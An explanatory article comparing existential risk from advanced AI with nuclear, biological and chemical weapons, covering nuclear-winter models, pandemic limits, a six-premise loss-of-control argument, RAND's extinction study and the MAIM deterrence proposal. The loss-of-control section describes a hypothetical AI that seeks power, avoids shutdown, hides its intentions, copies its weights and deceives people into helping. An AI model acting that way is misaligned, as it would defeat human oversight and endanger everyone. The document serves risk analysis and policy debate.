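# How the risk from advanced AI compares with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

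## What is being compared, and what it means for a constraint to bind

Researchers, officials and company executives often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a possible threat to human survival. The best-known comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that the world should make it "a global priority" to reduce the danger that AI will cause human extinction, as it should with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

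The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Others had worked on older dangers, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for work on nuclear winter. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

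The headline of that release put the extinction risk from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signed sentence is weaker, because it ranks priorities without giving probabilities. A person could sign it while thinking nuclear war far more or far less likely than an AI catastrophe. It mentions pandemics in general, including natural ones, and omits chemical weapons. The signatures are good evidence that many people who build AI take the danger seriously, but they provide little evidence of how large it is compared with the others.

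### The main terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. This includes outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not disasters from which humanity would eventually recover, however terrible.

In the main forecasting studies, a global catastrophe means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With a world population above eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive.

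Weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a looser term. In 1948, a UN commission applied the term to "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, found more than 40 definitions with some official standing, most of them variants of five. Here the term covers only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the three classes that the main disarmament treaties address. It excludes radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

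The 1948 clause on future weapons covers things built to destroy, a description that does not fit advanced AI well. Advanced AI here means general-purpose AI at or above the level of the strongest current models, including systems that would surpass human experts. Most of its uses are peaceful, and the same system may help both a medical researcher and a criminal.

### Three classes of weapon

A nuclear weapon releases energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction. It kills by blast, heat and radiation, and a single one can destroy the centre of a city. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026: Russia 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea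 60. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles. The world total has fallen since the cold war because Russia and the United States dismantle old warheads faster than new ones enter service. This trend is likely to reverse in the coming years, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Only two nuclear weapons have been used in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to about 210,000.

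Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to sicken or kill. Some of the diseases are contagious and can kill people far from where they were released. No government today acknowledges having such weapons, but several have had them. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an extensive one in breach of its treaty obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The US government concluded in 2024 that Russia and North Korea both maintain offensive programmes, and repeated the finding on North Korea in 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). These are one government's intelligence judgements. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War account for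 most known deaths from biological weapons. Historians disagree about the toll, and the highest estimates are in the hundreds of thousands. In the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxicity of the chemical, and armies have used them more often than nuclear or biological weapons. In the First World War they killed about 100,000 soldiers and injured around a million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons*. Germany also murdered people with gas in the Holocaust. Later attacks were smaller. Egyptian chemical bombing killed some 1,500 people in Yemen in the 1960s, an attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 in August 2013, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 19 in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) puts the deaths since 1993 in the thousands,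 with many times more people injured. By 2023 every state that had declared a stockpile had destroyed what it declared. But inspectors later established that Syria had kept part of its programme and gone on using it, and analysts widely believe that North Korea holds a large stock.

All these deaths together, including those in the Holocaust's gas chambers, come to at most a hundredth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. The history of use is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. States have used two nuclear weapons in war and hold more than 12,000. Estimates of what a full nuclear exchange, an engineered pandemic or an AI catastrophe would do have to come from models and argument.

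### How an AI model is made

The models behind today's chatbots and AI agents consist of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for calculating with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) names algorithms, data and computing power as the ingredients.

The algorithm is the procedure. In a language model it turns a stretch of text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and ends with a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. At the outset the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. Training improves them. A computer takes a passage from the data, runs the model to predict the next word, and compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. For each weight it then works out whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would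 have made the error smaller, and it shifts the weight a little in that direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. If a higher weight would increase the error, the slope is positive and the computer lowers the weight. For a large model, the computer does this for billions of weights over trillions of words.

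This arithmetic takes compute, meaning both the processing work and the chips that do it. Training the strongest models occupies large data centres of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding successful answers, and connect it to software tools and safety filters.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training again, whereas someone who steals a warhead has only that one warhead. No engineer chooses the individual weights, so developers who know the training procedure exactly may still be unable to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

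### Routes to harm

Advanced AI could do great harm in three ways. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. An accident is a failure that nobody intends, such as a fault in a system that runs part of a power grid. Loss of control occurs when an AI system does harm by pursuing goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it.

A weapon can cause harm only through deliberate use or by accident. In 1979, for example, an accidental release from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. A contagious pathogen spreads beyond the control of whoever releases it, but it has no goal and does not plan how to evade a quarantine.

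People disagree most deeply about whether AI has the third route. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps, in work partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The "mirage" camp thinks people project extraordinary powers onto limited software. The "normal technology" camp expects AI to matter as electricity did, through decades of adoption by institutions, with humans and organisations still the only real actors. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that become actors themselves. Its main theoretical argument is that almost any ambitious goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both help it to reach the goal. This assumes that future systems will pursue goals persistently across many situations, which the other two camps doubt. Some people want to settle the matter with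 evidence from deployed systems, while others reply that clear evidence of the worst risks might arrive too late to be useful.

The risks also overlap, which complicates the comparison. Angela Kellett argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers as well as adding a new one. Security planners commonly calculate risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and AI may raise all three. If AI helped someone to cause a pandemic, the deaths would count towards the risk from both AI and biological weapons, so adding the two risks together would count those deaths twice.

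### When a constraint binds

How much AI adds to the danger from weapons depends on which obstacles make them hard to acquire. A binding constraint is the obstacle that decides whether an effort succeeds, so easing the others changes little. The term comes from economics and mathematical optimisation.

Suppose that a project has four stages, that it must pass all of them, and that success at one stage has no bearing on success at another. The chances are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.02. The overall chance is their product:

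0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0072, or 0.72%

| Stage | Chance of success | Overall chance if this stage became certain | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.80% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.90% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.44% | 2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 36% | 50 |

Making the third stage certain to succeed would only double the overall chance. Raising the fourth stage's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.2 would multiply the overall chance by ten, to 7.2%, even though that stage would still fail four times in five. The fourth stage is the binding constraint, because even a project certain to pass the first three would succeed only 2% of the time.

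This affects how to read tests of AI. Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than with only the tools they already had, usually the internet. A large uplift at the third stage would be a real finding, but the project would still be very likely to fail. A small uplift at the fourth stage could matter more. However, written advice may do little at the fourth stage if it depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily pass on in writing.

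The example simplifies reality in several ways, one of which is that it allows only one attempt. If a hundred groups each made an attempt with a 0.72% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 51%. If a single group could attempt the fourth stage fifty times, but every other stage only once, its overall chance would rise from 0.72% to about 23%. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a group that fails because it lacks some skill may keep failing for the same reason.

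Stages can also depend on one another. If the few groups able to pass the fourth stage were so competent that they would pass all the others too, the overall chance would be 2%, nearly three times the figure from simple multiplication. One form of help might make several stages easier at once, and a determined group might find a route that avoids the hardest stage. The example also begins after someone has decided to try, although for many governments the binding constraint has been the decision not to try. Nobody knows the true chances for a real weapons programme, so historians have to infer the binding constraint from where past efforts stalled.

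### The questions and the evidence

The comparison involves three questions. How does the existential threat from advanced AI compare with that from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons? Which constraints have stopped states and groups from acquiring these weapons? Does the mathematics underlying AI limit the spread of AI or the harm it can do?

The evidence on the size of the threat consists of physical models of how many people could die, analogies with earlier technologies, and forecasts. The forecasters include subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts), but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. The evidence on constraints is better. Governments and groups have tried to acquire all three classes of weapon, and case histories show where many of them failed, although secrecy still leaves gaps. Controlled trials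 test whether AI removes an obstacle by having some participants attempt a task with AI and others without it, and the record of systems in use shows what people have done with AI outside the laboratory. Unlike these sources, a mathematical theorem can rule something out completely, but only for systems that meet its assumptions.

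## Could any of them kill everyone? Physical models and scenario analyses

Extinction is a much stricter test than global catastrophe. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave more than 80 million alive, about the population of Germany. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists nuclear weapons, engineered biology and AI among the human-made threats. It concludes that extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out.

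Whether a weapon could kill everyone depends largely on whether its harm can spread beyond the place of attack. Soot can spread the harm after a nuclear war, and infection can after a biological attack, but a chemical attack has no comparable way to spread.

### Nuclear war: from burning cities to failed harvests

The blast, heat and radiation from nuclear explosions would kill people in and around the targets, but the danger to everyone else comes mainly from smoke. An explosion over a city can start many fires at once. Where fuel is dense and the wind is light, they may merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. This happened in Hamburg, Dresden and Hiroshima during the Second World War. Fires that run short of oxygen give off soot, which absorbs sunlight.

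The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot goes. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within weeks. Higher up, the sun warms the soot, and the air around it rises and carries it into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where it can stay for years. Robock, Oman and colleagues found this rise in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), which simulated a war fought with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. The soot then spreads around the world and dims the sun, causing a nuclear winter. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, rainfall drops, growing seasons shorten, and damage to the ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light through.

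Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) followed the chain as far as food supplies. They put six different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight to drive models of crops and sea fisheries, and worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war. Four of their six cases show the range:

| War | Warheads used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine by end of year two | Famine deaths as share of population |
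|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan, larger arsenals | 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010. On these figures, a war between two regional powers could pass the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe through hunger alone, with most of the deaths in countries that took no part in the war. In the largest case, crop calories fall by around 90% three to four years after the war, and farmland cools by up to 14.8 °C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C cooler than now in the last ice age.

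These death tolls depend on how people respond as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops, stored food runs out in the first year, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops or greenhouses. If people instead shared food equally worldwide, wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Other simplifications make the estimates too low, because the model leaves out radioactive contamination, ultraviolet damage and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and the count stops at the end of the second year, before harvests reach their lowest point.

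Even in the worst case, more than a billion people are still alive at that date. Australia and New Zealand fare best because their wheat harvests hold up, although both would probably receive many refugees.

### How much soot would rise

Every row of the table assumes a given amount of soot, the step in the chain that scientists dispute most. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They used the smallest India–Pakistan war, with 100 warheads. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the usual 5 million, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 km, and rain soon removed much of it. None of the runs produced a nuclear winter, and the effects on global temperature were small and faded within five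 years.

They also ran the same climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere from the start, and got results much like those of earlier studies. So the two camps largely agree about the effects of soot at that height but disagree about whether it gets there.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) traces the dispute to a few choices about how to model the fire. Reisner's team did not want to model an attack on a foreign city, so they used a suburb of Atlanta. Robock and others objected that the suburb held less than a tenth as much fuel per square metre as any of the Indian and Pakistani cities in their own studies, too little for a firestorm. They also objected that the team simulated only 40 minutes of burning, although the wartime firestorms lasted for hours, and assumed dry, stable air. In moist air, rising smoke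 forms storm clouds, which release heat that can lift the smoke further.

Reisner's team replied with new simulations. Four times as much fuel produced only about twice as much soot, and 72 times as much fuel produced about six times as much soot, because the fire ran out of oxygen. They added that they had probably overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, because they had assumed that all the carbon in the fuel became soot. They also argued that concrete buildings burn poorly, that rubble smothers fires, and that rain from the storm clouds might remove as much soot as the extra heat lifted.

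A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached a conclusion between those of the other two. Its study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), found that the effect on the climate depends on what burns. According to ZME Science, fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The main unknown is therefore how much fuel real cities contain, which surveyors could measure.

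Large forest fires provide only a partial check on the theory. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 heated up in the sun and rose into the stratosphere, as the theory predicts. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, and the smallest war in the table is assumed to put 250 times as much.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee traced the chain from explosion to famine and listed what scientists do not know at each step. It found the largest gaps at the two ends, in how cities burn and how societies would respond, and warned that uncertainty accumulates along the chain. It did no modelling of its own, gave no death toll, and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit. It thought states would more plausibly use about half of their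 arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number used in the war in the table that kills five billion people.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have mostly found severe cooling and weapons laboratories mostly have not, and he suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement. This is a reason for joint studies, but the Livermore results fit the pattern poorly, and we cannot infer how much of a modern city would burn from who employs a scientist. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until then, the estimate of five billion deaths is best read as what would follow if a very large war put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and it is unsettled whether such a war would do so.

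### Pandemics: the worst so far, and worse ones

Unlike soot, pathogens reproduce, so a small release could in principle reach the whole world. Death tolls for the older natural pandemics are rough estimates. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350, and perhaps 5% to 15% of people worldwide. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and COVID-19 killed well under 1%. The worst regional collapse followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. The population there may have fallen by as much as 90% in little more than a century, although war, enslavement and hunger caused some of the deaths.

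None of these came close to ending the species, and only the Black Death might have approached a global catastrophe as forecasters define it. This record is less reassuring about engineered pandemics. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, whereas a person who wanted to kill could select for lethality. A natural outbreak usually begins in one place and gives everyone else some warning, but a deliberate attack might do neither. People also travel far more now than in 1350, but back then they had no vaccines and did not know what caused the disease.

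Even a very lethal disease would be hard to make lethal enough to kill everyone. It would have to infect almost exactly 100% of people and kill almost exactly 100% of those it infected. But people differ in their immunity, some live on remote islands or in polar stations, and others would isolate themselves as the news got worse. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, calculates in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors. A few thousand could be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in two million.

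### Why chemical weapons stay local

Toxic chemicals do not reproduce, so the number of deaths depends on the size of the release and how many people are close enough to take in a harmful dose. As a cloud drifts, it mixes with clean air and becomes less concentrated. If it doubles in length, width and height, its concentration falls to an eighth. Sunlight, water and soil also break down many toxic chemicals.

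The worst chemical accident on record, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, killed thousands of people, nearly all of whom lived within a few kilometres. To threaten everyone in this way, an attacker would have to release chemicals wherever people live. A chemical could have worldwide effects only by changing the air or the climate. RAND has examined that possibility, but it has little to do with the chemical weapons that armies have used.

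### AI: an argument in place of a model

Climate scientists can model the effects of nuclear war from the measured behaviour of soot and sunlight, but no physical model exists for estimating deaths from an AI system's abilities. Catastrophic misuse of AI would largely involve the weapons already discussed, while the case for loss of control rests on an argument rather than a physical model.

Taking that argument as far as extinction requires six premises.

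**People will build AI that surpasses them at the skills that win power**, such as planning, research, persuasion and hacking. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* objected in July 2025 that progress may stall, but rapid improvement since then has made that objection much weaker. A better objection is that AI learns fastest where answers are easy to check, while gaining power requires judgement about people and institutions, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Those who accept the premise reply that AI would not need to be better at everything, since a system that can run as thousands of copies may compensate for weaker judgement with speed and numbers.

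**Some of these systems will pursue goals persistently.** Customers want agents that can finish long jobs without supervision, and developers are trying to build them. This demand gives developers a reason to make systems persistent even if, as sceptics point out, a language model's apparent aims change with its instructions and it may have no goal of its own.

**Those goals will differ from what the developers intended.** Klare (2026) writes as if this premise were certain in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, claiming that a superintelligent AI "will owe zero loyalty to its human creators". The premise does not follow from high intelligence alone. Training has made current models helpful most of the time, and developers can correct the faults they find. But training rewards behaviour, and two systems with different goals may behave identically while someone is checking. Observed misbehaviour by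 AI systems gives the premise some support, although people have so far been able to stop the systems involved.

**A system with the wrong goals will try to gain power and avoid being shut down**, because both help with almost any goal. But that may not be reason enough. Most people would like more money and do not rob banks, and an AI with limited aims might likewise do better by cooperating. However, people cooperate partly because none of them could defeat all the others, and a system that far outmatched its opponents would lack that motive.

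**People will fail to stop it.** The objection from physical facts is strongest here. AI has no body, and it runs on chips in buildings that people own, with electricity that people supply. But a capable system might hide its intentions until it was hard to switch off, copy its weights to other computers, and get people to work for it by paying or deceiving them. It might also take control of robots. RAND researchers warn of a future in which "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Stronger models have been released since.

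**Losing control will end in extinction, or in a permanent loss of humanity's future.** One objection is that an AI might have no reason to kill anyone, and that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. The usual reply is that an AI could kill people without hating them if it had a use for the land and energy they depend on. The premise also doesn't require anyone to die, because if people survived but could never again decide their own future, that would still be an existential catastrophe by the standard definition.

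The conclusion depends on all six premises, which helps explain why informed people disagree so much about it. Someone who gives each premise a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a 74% chance. At 80% each, the result is 26%, and at 50% each it is under 2%. No current measurement can settle which estimate is right. AI could still be dangerous even if the argument fails, because misuse requires at most the first premise.

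### RAND's attempt to find a way

Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined the last premise in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction. They considered three means that an AI might use.

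Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, they write, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live too far apart for the warheads to hit them all, there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The dispute over soot does not change this finding, because even Xia's largest estimate leaves many people alive.

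The team thought that engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone they reached, but that the AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and quotes its conclusion that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

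The third means was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute, since people could do the same without it. Anyone attempting it would also have to make the gases on a vast industrial scale and hide this from the rest of the world.

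In all three cases, extinction was plausible only if someone was deliberately aiming for it. The team concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

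An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail to kill everyone. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

The method is better at ruling out known routes to extinction than unknown ones. The nuclear finding is solid because it rests on counting warheads and people. But three researchers cannot list everything a more capable planner might think of, so their failure to find other routes is weak evidence that none exist. The team also acknowledged that an attacker might combine several methods, and that survivors of a first disaster would be more vulnerable to the next one.

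The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, makes a different criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI would be in no hurry and could set some people against others, as rulers have done in past genocides. If that is right, the means of killing matter less than the loss of control that precedes it. But the criticism assumes what the other five premises have to establish, and no calculation like RAND's could confirm or refute it.

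### After the first blow

Nuclear winter and pandemics weaken with time. In the more severe of the two simulations that Hess compares, the amount of soot falls by nearly two-thirds about every eight years. An epidemic fades when it runs out of people to infect. Neither can seek out survivors, so anyone who lives through the worst years has a good chance of surviving the rest.

A hostile AI could keep attacking the survivors. Ten attacks that each killed 90% of the people still alive would reduce a population of eight billion to less than one person. Real attacks would not kill such a constant share, because the survivors of each would be the people who were hardest to reach. Still, the arithmetic illustrates why persistence matters more for extinction than the size of the first attack.

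To persist after killing everyone, an AI would have to meet the last condition on RAND's list, which is to keep running without human maintainers. This is demanding because data centres need power stations, spare parts and repair crews, all of which people run today. An AI that killed its maintainers before it could replace them would soon stop working. Until robots can run an industrial economy without human help, causing human extinction would defeat almost any goal an AI might have. However, this would not protect people from an AI that wanted to keep them alive and under its control.

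AI also differs from the weapons in that it could use them. In all three of RAND's scenarios, the AI causes harm with warheads, pathogens or gases. To that extent, it would face the same obstacles as a government or terrorist group that wanted those things, including the need for materials, equipment and skilled people.

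## Reasoning by analogy: is AI like a nuclear weapon?

There is no physical model of an AI catastrophe, so people reason from earlier technologies, most often the atomic bomb. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects these examples and concludes that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over at least fifty others.

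An argument by analogy infers that two things that share some features also share another. The inference is only as strong as the link between the shared features and the inferred one. AI and nuclear technology are both dangerous and dual-use, meaning that people can use them for peaceful or harmful ends, but these similarities alone do not show that a policy that worked for one will work for the other.

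### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched scholarly databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. The review includes only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. These criteria exclude works that dismiss the analogy in a paragraph, so the sample leans towards authors who expected to learn something from it.

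The works deal with four problem areas:

- **The early years of a new technology.** These studies run from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body.
- **International security.** The subjects here are arms races, deterrence and the spread of weapons.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many authors consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.
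- **Domestic safety rules.** This newer group looks at how governments license nuclear plants, investigate incidents and assign liability for accidents.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its extreme security. He infers that a leading AI developer could not count on a long secret lead for its safety work. Stafford and colleagues combined theories of arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

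The authors Hatz reviewed mostly agree that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, could transform society, matter to military power and might cause a global disaster. They also agree on the main differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, outsiders find it harder to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger.

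Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, which help them describe exactly where AI differs from nuclear weapons. They also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably fail too. Because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of the bomb, it is also easier to propose something as ambitious for AI.

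This is a convincing defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it doesn't help us judge how dangerous AI is. As some of the reviewed authors acknowledge, nuclear history also happened only once, so nobody can say how much of the outcome was luck.

### Purpose, ownership and visible harm

A nuclear weapon has one purpose, but nuclear technology also has civilian uses. A country can run power stations without making bomb-grade material, which gives inspectors a fairly clear way to tell civilian from military use. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI allows no such distinction, because the same system that helps a chemist design a drug might help a terrorist.

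Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, add that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to all-or-nothing. Even one old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas an old, crude AI model changes very little. AI's value rises with its performance, as the value of engines and aircraft did. They make an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which might give whoever built it a lasting advantage. Much of the disagreement about the analogy is over whether that exception is realistic.

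AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have controlled them ever since. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. A treaty between states can therefore restrain AI only if each government can restrain its own companies. For this reason, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) treats governing AI at home as more urgent than building international frameworks.

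Gibbons nevertheless sees a similarity in who makes the decision. The American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company may decide almost alone to release a model that could eventually contribute to harm on a similar scale. The comparison is a useful warning about concentrated power, but it is weaker as an account of how the harm would happen. A launch order could kill millions within the hour, while the harm from a released model depends on what many other people do with it. Gibbons quotes a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay arguing that nuclear history has nothing comparable to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them, though it can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

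Gibbons also objects to framing AI policy as a Manhattan Project, and wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats. The wartime project had a definite goal, a working bomb, and everyone could tell when the scientists had reached it, but AI development has no obvious end point. Officials who imagine one may take risks to get there first, even if the lead turns out to be worth little a few months later.

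Hiroshima showed the world what a nuclear weapon does, and Klyman and Piliero see nuclear governance as a response to the bombing. No comparable event has shown the harm AI could cause, which may be spread across millions of small events.

For this reason, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack prefer to compare AI to nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. In a nuclear winter, disruption spreads from one global system to another in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples of such disruption from AI are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media. They also warn that treating AI as a sudden, total catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

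Nuclear winter is a better analogy for harm that accumulates. But it begins with explosions that nobody could miss, and its effects follow from measurable physics, though scientists dispute how much soot it would involve. Neither is true of political polarisation. A sudden loss of control over AI, if it is possible at all, would look more like the catastrophe that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack want people to stop picturing.

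### Mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means persuading an opponent that attacking would do it more harm than good. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States had more and better nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and aimed to keep that lead. As the gap narrowed, states sought a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back. By the early 1960s much of the American advantage had gone, and policy shifted towards mutual assured destruction (MAD), according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

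Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike, so the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters each from attacking, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains. Each side's retaliatory forces are safe, but its cities are exposed. Anything that upsets this arrangement is dangerous, including a good defence, because a country that could block retaliation might risk attacking first. The superpowers kept looking for such advantages, and later negotiated treaties to limit the most destabilising weapons. New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

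### The proposed counterpart for AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an AI version in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument, which has four steps:

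1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might overpower every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. Rivals could not rely on a promise of good behaviour, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. They would also be in danger if its makers lost control of it.
3. Rivals are able to stop such a project, because it needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
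4. A state that expects sabotage will hold back, or at least choose less alarming methods.

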